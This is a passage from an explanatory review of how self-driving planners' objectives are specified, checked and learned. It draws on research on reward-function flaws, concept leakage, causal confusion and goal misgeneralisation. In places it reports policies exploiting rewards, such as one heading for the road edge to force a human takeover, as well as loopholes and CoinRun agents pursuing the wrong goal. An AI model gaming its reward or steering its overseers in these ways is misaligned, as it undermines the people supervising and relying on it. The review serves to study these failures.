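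An algorithm then searches 21,216 simulated highway situations for those that would most increase the person's belief in the true weights. A merge beside another car is much more informative than an empty road, which reveals almost nothing about the weights because cautious and aggressive cars drive the same way on it.

A perfect learner needed only one example, since no other set of weights would have produced exactly that trajectory. People cannot notice such small differences between trajectories, so Huang and colleagues also modelled learners who would keep any set of weights that predicted a similar-looking trajectory. After seeing the examples, participants predicted which of four trajectories the car would follow in each of six new situations. Those who saw examples chosen for the imperfect learner did significantly better than those who saw the single example, but not significantly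 better than those who had watched the car in eight random situations.

Participants tended to overgeneralise. Those who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, came to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither. When the algorithm also had to include both kinds of behaviour, participants did better than the random group, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The number of examples made almost no difference. A manufacturer that showed customers only its car's most cautious moments could give them a worse idea of how the car behaves than if it had shown them no examples of those situations.

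The method makes an objective understandable to people who could not write it down, but it assumes that the car behaves optimally for a known set of weights and that people already know which features matter. A car trained by imitation has no such weights, and one trained on a good objective may not follow it in every situation. Huang and colleagues tested only one set of weights, on simulated three-lane highways with a single other car.

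### What the names leave out

Any planner that scores only named concepts risks losing information that none of them covers. A ball rolling out between two parked cars matters because a child may follow it, but if no concept covers that, the score ignores it. Adding concepts reduces the problem, but it makes the display harder to read and requires someone to anticipate cases like the ball.

CW-Net appears to avoid this loss, since it drives about as well as the original planner. But its classifier is usually wrong when it reports a concept, so a planner that relied only on what the concept names mean would probably have driven worse. The concept values probably carry information that their names don't describe. Each value is a continuous number, and a small difference in the value for a cyclist concept, such as 0.31 instead of 0.34, can pass on details about a trajectory that have nothing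 to do with cyclists. Researchers who study concept-based models call this leakage.

The way CW-Net chooses a trajectory makes leakage more plausible. Its training labels describe the type of scenario, but the planner ranks several trajectories within the same scenario, so the ranking depends entirely on how the concept values differ between them. Some of those differences make sense, because one path may pass closer to the cyclist than another. Others may exist only because they helped the reward layer copy the original planner. In that case, the explanation would still be faithful in the narrow sense that these numbers determined the choice, but "close to cyclist" would no longer describe what the number measured. Engineers could test for leakage by rounding every concept to yes or no and checking whether the car still drives as well.

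A readable score also covers only the options the planner proposed. If the part of the network that generates candidates produces only waiting and passing quickly, the car will wait, and its scores for risk and progress will look sensible. To find the problem, an engineer would have to notice that passing slowly was never a candidate.

A readable score leaves the computation before it as hard to read as it was. CW-Net and SafeDQN both take descriptions of road users as input, so other software has already done the difficult work of turning images into objects. An end-to-end policy has no such description unless its designers add one. They could require the policy to name the objects it detects, then predict where each will go, then score its options, with each step depending only on the one before. This would rebuild much of the modular system that end-to-end driving was meant to replace,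 although the designers could still train all the parts together.

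## Can what people want from driving be written or learned as an objective?

A manufacturer can publish its reward function, or build it into the planner in readable form, and still have the priorities wrong. Knox and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. They examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers had left out. Most of the reward functions failed simple tests. The policies are now out of date, but the tests apply to any driving score.

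### Eight checks on a reward function

| Check | Sign of trouble | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, with 2 more arguable |
| Preference order | The worse of two drives scores higher | 7 of the 9 reward functions they could test |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even at a high crash rate | All 9 |
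| Loopholes | The policy learns bad behaviour that the reward pays for | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing terms | Something people care about has no effect on the score | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy drives well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the training problem | 9 of 10 papers |

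A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. The other four checks give warnings that a designer should look into.

Shaping is the most common fault because it solves a problem early in training, when a policy almost never reaches its destination and so learns very little from a reward for arriving. Designers therefore add rewards for habits that usually help. In the 13 papers, these included keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and staying in the same lane. But each habit is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

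A legitimate term such as fuel cost also discourages a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues reply that people really want to save fuel. With the right weight, the penalty for using fuel is tiny next to that for a collision, and any trade between the two leaves people better off overall. By contrast, a policy that collects more lane-centre bonuses may leave them worse off. Shaping does no harm if it leaves the best policy unchanged, as the Φ term described earlier does, but none of the eight closely examined papers with shaped rewards offered such a guarantee.

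For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score. One of them, written for a roundabout, adds the car's speed in metres per second to its score every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision. At 5 m/s, the car makes up that penalty in two tenths of a second. In their reconstruction of the reward published with the CARLA simulator, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

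These rewards still discourage crashing somewhat, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits any later reward. On the roundabout, a completed drive scores 1,225, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores about 600, and a parked car scores −50. The fault matters when a safe arrival is unlikely, because a person would then stay at home, but the policy scores higher by setting off.

### How much crash risk a reward accepts

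The two remaining reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. Let q be the probability that a drive ends in a crash. Driving and staying parked have equal value when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

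One of the two came from Isele and colleagues, who wrote it in 2018 for crossing junctions. It deducts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and it adds 1 when the car gets across. A four-second crossing therefore earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and a car that sits still until the 20-second limit earns −1. This gives

$$q = \frac{0.8 - (-1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165$$

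Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the limit is one collision every 110 metres.

The other reward function was the strictest of the nine, with a limit of one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared these limits with the collision rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, adjusted to what it would be if they drove drunk. For the adjustment, they used an estimate from earlier research that drinking multiplies the risk by 37. A policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would be acceptable under even the strictest reward function. This implies that the teenagers would drive roughly 2,000 km per collision when drunk and around 75,000 km when sober.

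The comparison is rough. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, junctions are more dangerous per metre than most roads, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where crashes injure no one. But these differences are too small to explain the gap. If nothing else in the junction reward changed, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require a collision rate as low as the drunk teenager's, and to nearly 7 million to require one as low as the sober teenager's.

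Designers had a reason for setting a low penalty for collisions. A policy trained from scratch crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or keeping the penalty low at first and raising it as the driving improves. Developers today usually start from a better policy already, because they train it by imitation before they apply any reward, so they have less excuse for a low penalty than researchers had in 2018.

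### The same test on today's scores

PDMS looks much stricter because causing a collision with another road user sets the score to 0. This gives avoiding such collisions absolute priority when the outcome is certain, but a policy has to choose before it knows the outcome, and training raises its average score.

Suppose a car starts at rest in a scene where it could have moved forward, but stays there. It gets no points for progress and full points for safety margin and comfort, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect drive scores 1 and a collision 0, so the formula above gives a break-even crash rate of q = (1 − 0.58)/1, or about 0.42. A policy that drives perfectly in 58% of such scenes and hits someone in the other 42% has the same average score as one that never moves. Under EPDMS, the longer version, a stationary car can score up to 11/16, which lowers the break-even crash rate to about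 31%.

PDMS was built to rank planners on recorded scenes. Its risk tolerance may not matter much for that purpose, but it matters more when developers use the same formula as a training reward. The following invented planners keep their margins and drive smoothly in every scene where they do not collide.

| Planner | Scenes without a collision | Progress in those scenes | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
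| A | 98% | 80% | 89.8 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 91.0 |

Planner B scores higher despite having two and a half times as many collisions. The rules-only version of DriveDPO made a similar but milder trade-off, but its total score also fell, so the formula did penalize it.

In their survey of post-training, Yang and colleagues note that developers of such composite rewards usually tune the weights by hand and do not always report the rules by which one term cancels another. The total reward can also rise because the policy has exploited an easy component, even if the driving has not improved overall. Yang and colleagues recommend analysing gains component by component, which would expose planner B at once, and using harder test scenes, where differences between components are more likely to show.

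### How a policy exploits a flawed reward

In the best-known loophole, a car that is rewarded for every metre driven towards its destination, and not penalised for driving away from it, collects unlimited reward by going round the block and never arriving. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers. They think designers had probably met such behaviour and adjusted the reward until it stopped. Their one example is mild. A racing policy took slower lines through bends because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track. They dislike the usual term for such behaviour, "reward hacking", because it implies that the policy is at fault when it has correctly maximised a badly designed reward.

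Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case closer to ordinary traffic. An obstacle blocks the road, and a human driver would wait for as long as it stayed there. If the reward function penalizes every second of delay, the total may eventually exceed the penalty for a crash, and the car then gets a higher reward by driving into the obstacle.

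The junction reward shows how this depends on details that few people would think of as priorities. It subtracts 0.05 a second, so without a time limit or discounting, waiting 200 seconds behind a double-parked van would lose as much reward as hitting it. Isele and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so even waiting for ever loses only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, a tenth of the collision penalty, and the incentive to crash disappears. An engineer who later raised the discount factor to make the car plan further ahead could bring that incentive back without changing the reward.

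Li and colleagues' work on human takeovers supplied two more cases. One policy outscored the human expert despite its collisions, and another headed for the edge of the road to make the supervisor take over. Both policies learned to do what their training rewarded, which is a different failure from learning the wrong goal when the reward is correct.

### Terms that are hard to define

More careful designers could fix badly chosen numbers, but some of what people want is also hard to define. This is true even of progress, which looks like the easiest term because the designer can reward the fraction of the route completed. Knox and colleagues imagine two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes. How bad it is to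 be left halfway depends on what the passenger was going to do at the destination. Someone going to a pharmacy might need urgent medicine or want a snack, and the car usually has no information about which.

Obeying the law is hard to measure in a single unit, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, hours spent with police and courts, and perhaps time in prison. Even a total of these penalties would leave out the harm the offence did to everyone else.

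Comfort involves more than smooth motion. Many people have been frightened by a driver who braked later than they would have, even though the driver had seen the danger and the car stopped safely. A term for acceleration and jerk would miss that fear. Surveying passengers after every ride would annoy them. Knox and colleagues suggest watching whether passengers use the service again.

Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers that left comfort out of their rewards. They warn that a penalty for hard braking, which some other papers used, can conflict with safety. They also found that many collision penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

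Even when every term is defined, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Knox and colleagues propose expressing all the terms in money, so that they can be added without weights. Governments already put a monetary value on the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million as the value of one statistical life, meaning many small reductions in risk that together prevent one death.

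Suppose that passing the double-parked van saves two minutes and that the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, so the time saved is worth about 67 cents. Passing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1-in-17-million chance of killing someone, ignoring injuries and damage. This calculation determines how much risk to accept, and it counts a cyclist's life the same as a passenger's. But no planner can estimate the risk of a single manoeuvre to one part in 17 million, and putting the right price on risk helps only to the extent that the car can predict that risk.

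### What comparisons between trajectories leave out

Training on people's judgements of which trajectory is better avoids much of this, because people can tell that one ride was more comfortable without having to define comfort. But Yang and colleagues point out that the policy learns little from a comparison unless the two trajectories differ in a way that exposes a real trade-off, such as comfort against safety.

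Rare dangers are the hardest to include. If a hazard appears in one driving scene in 10,000, a random set of 2,037 scenes, the number used to train VL-DPO, has about an 18% chance of containing it. If the set doesn't contain it, a preference-trained policy's behaviour in that situation would depend on what its judges thought about other situations. In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues note that critical events are scarce in recorded driving, and argue that engineers should focus their labelling where the policy's decisions are uncertain or the risk is high.

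Engineers can choose or construct dangerous scenes. Yang and colleagues describe one system that builds pairs of good and bad trajectories from risky scenes, and others that learn from moments when a human driver took over. These methods work for dangers that someone has already thought of or encountered.

A person who watches a recorded manoeuvre also sees how it turned out. If a car passes the van quickly and nothing comes the other way, the clip shows efficient driving but not the 40% risk that the quick pass carried in the earlier example. Judges could compensate by imagining what might have happened, but the policy would then learn from their guesses about risk as well as from their priorities.

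Knox and colleagues see no way to check a reward learned in this way without already knowing the true objective. They consider blind trust in such a reward unacceptable for a car and offer their own checks as a partial test. The parked-car comparison needs only the scores of three drives, so it works as well on a neural network as on a formula.

### Whose preferences count

People also want different things from a car. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had thirty people drive the same twenty simulated situations, including overtaking, merging and pedestrian crossings, with a steering wheel and pedals. Each driver answered questions about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. The researchers trained one network to summarise these answers and another to summarise how the person drove, so that the two summaries matched for the same person and differed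 between people. The planner takes the summary of the answers as an extra input and drives more like that person.

Passengers can also state a wish for the current trip, such as "I'm late for work". During training, the reward changes to suit it:

$$R = w_s\,\mathbb{1}[\text{TTC} \ge \beta] \;+\; w_e\,e^{-\alpha\,|v - v_{\text{pref}}|} \;+\; w_c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{smooth}]$$

The first term rewards the car for keeping its time to collision (TTC) above a minimum β, the second for staying near a preferred speed, and the third for steering and accelerating gently. A language model takes the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes the three weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds, including β. Aggressive instructions raise the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency. Wang and colleagues report that people could recognise individual drivers' styles in the result, and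 that the planner adapted to instructions while staying safe.

The design makes clear what a passenger is choosing. At 10 m/s, a minimum time to collision of three seconds keeps the car at least 30 metres from a stationary obstacle, and a minimum of one and a half seconds keeps it at least 15 metres away. If the obstacle is a person crossing the road, she bears most of the risk of the shorter gap without having any say in it. A manufacturer could let passengers adjust only what affects people inside the car, such as how gently it accelerates, and fix the margins around everyone else. However, some settings, such as speed, affect both groups.

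Personal settings are one case of a wider problem. The people affected by a driving policy include its passengers, the taxi company, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and local residents. The weight each group deserves may vary with the place and the vehicle, so Knox and colleagues conclude that the ideal might be many reward functions, or one that takes the local context as an input. They found no research on measuring how well a reward function serves the people it affects.

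The choice of judges can determine how the car behaves. Suppose that in the van example passengers would give risk a weight of 1, and cyclists, who may be coming the other way, would give it a weight of 6. The car would pass slowly if all the judges were passengers and wait if they were all cyclists. If nine in ten judges are passengers and the rest are cyclists, the average weight is 1.5, and the car passes. More data from the same panel would make this result more precise but no fairer to the cyclists.

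This kind of disagreement also limits a written objective, but people can see what is in dispute. If a council publishes a weight of 1.5, it can expect cyclists to respond. To challenge a preference-trained policy in the same way, cyclists would have to find out who the judges were.

### Rewards that respond to danger before a crash

Defenders of the approach can reply that many of these faults have known remedies. One is to stop treating safety as a penalty that arrives only on impact. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, penalise the car for getting too close to other road users, with a required gap that depends on speed. Behind another vehicle, the gap is

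$$r = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

It assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead, moving at speed v_other, brakes as hard as it can (b_max), while the car accelerates at its maximum rate a for a reaction time ρ and then brakes only gently, at rate b. With the settings used, a car approaching the parked van at 4 m/s should keep 5.7 metres away, and at 6 m/s, 9.7 metres. The penalty grows smoothly as the gap shrinks, so the policy is penalised long before it hits anything. A drive that runs out of time ends without a penalty, so that the car isn't discouraged from waiting when it has to.

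Researchers trained policies in simulation to cross junctions without traffic lights, using camera images and LiDAR as input. They compared the full reward with a version that lacked the risk term.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with | Left the road, without → with | Reached the goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
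| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, but the car still crashed in a fifth to two-fifths of its drives. It also left the road much more often, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off for keeping its distance from others. Here too, adding a new term to the objective made the car do worse on an existing one.

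The new reward does not pass all the checks either. It includes a term for staying near the centre of the lane, which Knox and colleagues class as shaping. They would probably say the same of the risk term, since one of their examples is a reward for keeping away from other vehicles. But near misses frighten people even when nobody is hurt, so a term that penalises them measures something people care about. The risk tolerance is harder to defend. Reaching the goal adds up to 50 points and a collision at top speed subtracts 50. If only these two terms are counted, staying put has the same expected reward as a drive with a one-in-two chance of a crash. The researchers ranked most of their objectives by a fixed rule but tuned the weight on these outcomes by experiment.

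### Scoring a reward against human judgement

A designer who is adjusting weights by hand usually has to train a policy to find out whether they are any good. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, gives a quicker answer. It takes pairs of trajectories that a person has already compared and measures how often the reward function agrees:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{\sqrt{(n_{+} + n_{-} + t_r)(n_{+} + n_{-} + t_h)}}$$

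Here n₊ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person's ratings agree, and n₋ is the number on which they disagree. Of the tied pairs, t_r are tied only under the reward and t_h only in the person's ratings. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

In the van example, suppose a judge prefers the slow pass to waiting, and waiting to the quick pass. This ranking gives three pairs. With a risk weight of 0.5, the score orders only one pair as the judge does, so TAC is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. With a weight of 6, it orders two pairs correctly, and TAC is 0.33. With a weight of 2, it orders all three correctly, and TAC is 1. The designer learns which way to move the weight without training anything. But every weight between about 1.9 and 4.5 gives a TAC of 1, so the designer cannot use these three pairs to choose among them.

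Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested this coefficient (TAC) with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Each had to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, to match an expert's preferences. All 11 saw the total reward their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, and the six found the work about 30% less demanding. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Even the better group fell well short of the game's own reward function, which produces a landing every time.

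The six still changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned TAC into a loss, so that training could set the weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

The label y is 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and −1 if they preferred τ₂, and α sets how sharply the loss reacts to a difference in return. In the usual Bradley-Terry loss, a judgement that badly contradicts the learned reward continues to influence that reward. Here such a judgement has almost no effect because the tanh flattens out, which protects the reward from careless judges.

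They tried this in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. Labels that favoured shorter lap times produced a policy that lapped in 271 seconds on average, compared with 278 for the usual loss and 276 for the game's default reward. Labels that favoured aggressive racing produced a clearly different style from labels that favoured timid racing. For the aggressive style, training set the weight on collisions close to zero, consistent with those labels.

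That outcome shows how much TAC depends on whoever supplied the labels. A reward can agree with the labels perfectly and still give no penalty for hitting other cars. TAC also cannot detect a missing term unless some pair of trajectories exposes it. A reward that ignored red lights would get a perfect TAC score on any set of comparisons in which nobody ran one. The flat part of the loss is also a problem because it discounts judgements that the reward cannot fit, whether they come from a careless judge or from a group that consistently wants something different from the majority. Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling several experts' preferences to future work.

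### Correction from the road

An objective doesn't have to be right at first if people can keep correcting it. The red-light term in EPDMS was one such correction. A company with cars on the road can watch for takeovers, near misses, broken rules and awkward encounters, and use each one to create new training examples or change the reward.

Knox and colleagues' warning about trial and error applies to how the company adjusts the reward. If engineers keep changing it until one policy behaves well on the scenes they are testing, they may fit it to that policy and those scenes, with unknown effects elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept changes that come from a better understanding of what people want. The red-light term is such a change. Raising the progress weight because a policy drives too cautiously probably isn't, since the training method may be causing the caution.

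Yang and colleagues find that researchers still use most data of this kind offline, as a fixed set for a single round of post-training. They want a loop in which engineers use each failure to train the policy, then test the new policy on the same kind of case. Xu and colleagues add that a scene's value changes as the policy improves, because the policy no longer learns from cases that used to be hard. They recommend recording which data went into each version so that engineers can trace any loss of performance to its source.

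Field data also has gaps. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the system switches off or the safety driver takes control. Knox and colleagues note that this figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how serious the danger was. A cautious safety driver also lowers the figure while preventing collisions. And takeovers reflect the judgement of someone in the car. A cyclist who thinks the car passed too close cannot take the wheel, so the company learns of her objection only if its sensors flag the pass or she complains.

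## Does a policy trained on a good objective learn to pursue it?

Suppose a city council, a manufacturer and a panel of cyclists agree on a reward function, and it passes every check that Knox and colleagues propose. Training then adjusts a network's weights until its driving earns a high reward in the training scenes. The reward function does not become part of the network, and policies that would drive very differently elsewhere can score equally well in those scenes.

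In the van example, a policy that responds only to the hazard lights earns the full reward if every van in training has them on. On the road, it drives into a van whose driver forgot to switch the lights on. The reward function already penalises that collision heavily, so rewriting the function would not help.

### A wrong objective or a wrongly learned one

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a policy that has learned the wrong goal from one trained on a misspecified reward. Both behave badly, but only the policy with the misspecified reward still scores well on the reward function used in training. An engineer can therefore begin diagnosing a failure by scoring it with that function.

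A policy may also score low because it can no longer act capably. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only for policies that still act capably, but towards a goal other than the one they were trained on. "Goal" here means the reward that best predicts what the policy does, and doesn't imply intention.

| Failure | Behaviour near an unlit van | Training reward for that behaviour | What to change |
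|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Passes fast and too close | High | The reward function |
| Wrong goal learned | Drives smoothly into the van | Low | The range of training scenes |
| Lost competence | Swerves, stalls or leaves the road | Low | Practice in the situations where the policy fails |

To make "capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two accounts of a trajectory τ. In one, an agent is pursuing some reward function R. In the other, a device d is following a fixed rule without any goal:

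$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in new conditions and the first account still fits its behaviour better. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so this works better as a definition than as a test for cars.

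A policy trained on a good objective may still learn the wrong goal, which weakens Weinberger's case for controlling cars through their objectives. What the policy responds to on the street also depends on the scenes it trained in and the patterns its network learns most easily, and public debate does not settle those. He also proposes judging cars by their overall performance, which addresses the problem, but only in situations where someone measures that performance. His argument for not looking inside the network therefore depends on the tests as much as on the objective.

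### Causal confusion

Imitation learning is especially prone to this kind of error. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use the dashboard brake light from the earlier example to compare two networks that copy the same driver. The network trained on images of both the road and the light learns to brake when the light is on, while the one trained on the same images with the dashboard masked learns to brake for pedestrians.

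The light is an excellent cue for imitating the driver. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 29 of the 30 braking frames. It fails only in the first, when braking has to begin. But when the network drives the car, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car never stops.

That car is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In each, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a symbol on the screen in the games. Both learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not trained on. Given enough demonstrations, the network without the previous action performed nearly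 as well as the expert. The other network needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In *Pong*, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, and people had to intervene more than twice as often. The collision counts varied widely between runs.

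Current policies still receive similar cues. NAVSIM's inputs include the car's recent motion, and a car that is already slowing will probably still be slowing a moment later. The nuScenes policies that scored well without any view of the road show how much such cues can raise an imitation score.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues gave one network an on/off switch for each of its n inputs and trained it with random settings, so that it contained 2ⁿ candidate policies. They then ran some of the candidates and used the rewards to work out which inputs to switch off. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. The method doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate, because it found the fault without anyone reading the weights but also produced a list of the inputs the repaired policy relied on. It also needs inputs that each stand for one thing.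 Pixels don't, so for the games a second network first had to break each image down into a few dozen features.

Researchers are still working on causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to reduce it. *LEAD* examines a related problem in simulators, where the expert driver is a program with data on hidden objects and on what other vehicles will do. If the program brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the network trained to copy it has only the van in its input, so it can only learn to associate braking with some visible cue that happened to accompany it.

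### Goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning removes the dashboard trap, since a car that never brakes soon collides and loses reward. It doesn't remove the wider problem that a policy can learn to pursue something other than its training objective, as Langosco and colleagues showed with simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

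They got similar results in three other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and it earned rewards only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half.

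The CoinRun agent also had a learned value function, an estimate of future reward that guided its training. The estimate was high at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone who had read the value function correctly would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop. This mismatch can arise when a policy uses a value function only during training. Planners such as CW-Net avoid this particular mismatch because they choose the trajectory with the highest readable score.

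These experiments show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but they used small networks in games, so they do not show how often this happens in cars. The planners that drove straight into the hazards added by *ExceptionDrive* may have learned to follow the road regardless of what was on it, or they may have failed to recognise unfamiliar objects.

### Good plans and failed turns

Current planners also often fail at a more ordinary task, turning a corner. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading released models on 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that rebuild real streets as photorealistic scenes. Four of the models have NAVSIM scores, and on NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of their plans succeed under a strict rule. In the simulators, under a more lenient rule, the six models completed 36% of the turns on average, while the recorded human drives passed between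 88% and 100%. DrivoR, which scores about as well as people on NAVSIM, completed 13%, 38% and 54% of the turns in the three simulators.

This can be true even though Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, because planners can keep the same order on two tests and all do badly on one of them. Wang and colleagues also compared published results, and developers may retrain a method for Bench2Drive, as Shang and colleagues did with DriveDPO. Gao and colleagues tested the released networks without retraining them.

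About nine in ten failed turns involved no at-fault collision with another vehicle. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it. To find out why, Gao and colleagues intervened in the drives without changing anything inside the network. They took 88 turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. When the rotation was towards the model's weaker side, 22 of the turns failed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. They then took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, which was usually less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with three when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction.

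The models seem able to turn. When Gao and colleagues placed one of them at positions from the human drive, its plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in only 2% to 3% of frames inside junctions, compared with 12% when the model drove the car itself. This looks more like a loss of competence than a wrong goal, because small errors took the car into situations its training had not prepared it for. Some models more often failed by not taking the turn at all. A car that drives smoothly straight on might have learned to follow the road rather than the route, but the experiments do not settle whether this happened.

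### Shifted observations and mismatched objectives

A policy may do worse in a simulator simply because the images look different. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this effect, which they call observational domain shift, from a mismatch in objectives. When they kept the car's movements the same and changed only the source of the images, the plans got much worse. A learned correction to the network's internal representation of the scene recovered much of the lost performance, but policies still failed in closed-loop driving.

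Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to objective mismatch. A planner proposes a trajectory of H steps, but the car carries out only the first k before planning again. The score that matters is the total reward over a whole drive with this repeated replanning. Training on recordings in effect sets k equal to H, as if the car would follow each plan to the end and nobody would react to it. In tests on several planners, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once a drive lasted longer than a single plan.

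In the sense used above, this is a wrong objective even if the reward has the right terms and weights. A score such as PDMS can measure collisions and progress correctly and still average them over the wrong situations, namely those that human drivers reached. A council that spent months debating the weights would not have fixed this.

Optimising such a score harder may not help. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, and both were trained on NAVSIM. In Zhao and colleagues' closed-loop test with reactive traffic, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 31.9 out of 100 and DiffusionDrive scored 45.3. DiffusionDriveV2 also completed less of its routes (46% against 60%). This comparison covers one pair of planners, so it does not show that reinforcement learning generally makes closed-loop driving worse.

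Zhao and colleagues improved the planners without retraining them. At each step, their method gives every candidate trajectory a new score:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = R_k(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+k})] - \gamma^{H}\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+H})]$$

R_k is the reward for the part of the plan the car will carry out, and V is the value function. Subtracting the last term removes the reward expected after the plan ends, when predictions are least reliable. The car also keeps its old plan unless a new one scores higher, which stops it from switching back and forth. This method and the correction for images together raised DiffusionDriveV2's score to 54.0 and DiffusionDrive's to 62.7.

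### Training on the policy's own mistakes

People who favour optimisation can accept all this evidence and reply that engineers need better training methods, not explanations. If a policy fails in situations that human drivers never reached, engineers should let it drive, see where it goes wrong and train it there. DAgger, a method from 2011, has the policy drive while a teacher supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, then trains the policy on those corrections.

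Gao and colleagues tried this on openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping model that its makers did not design to turn at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters, first on recorded driving and then with DAgger in one simulator, AlpaSim.

| Simulator | Turns passed before | Turns passed after both stages |
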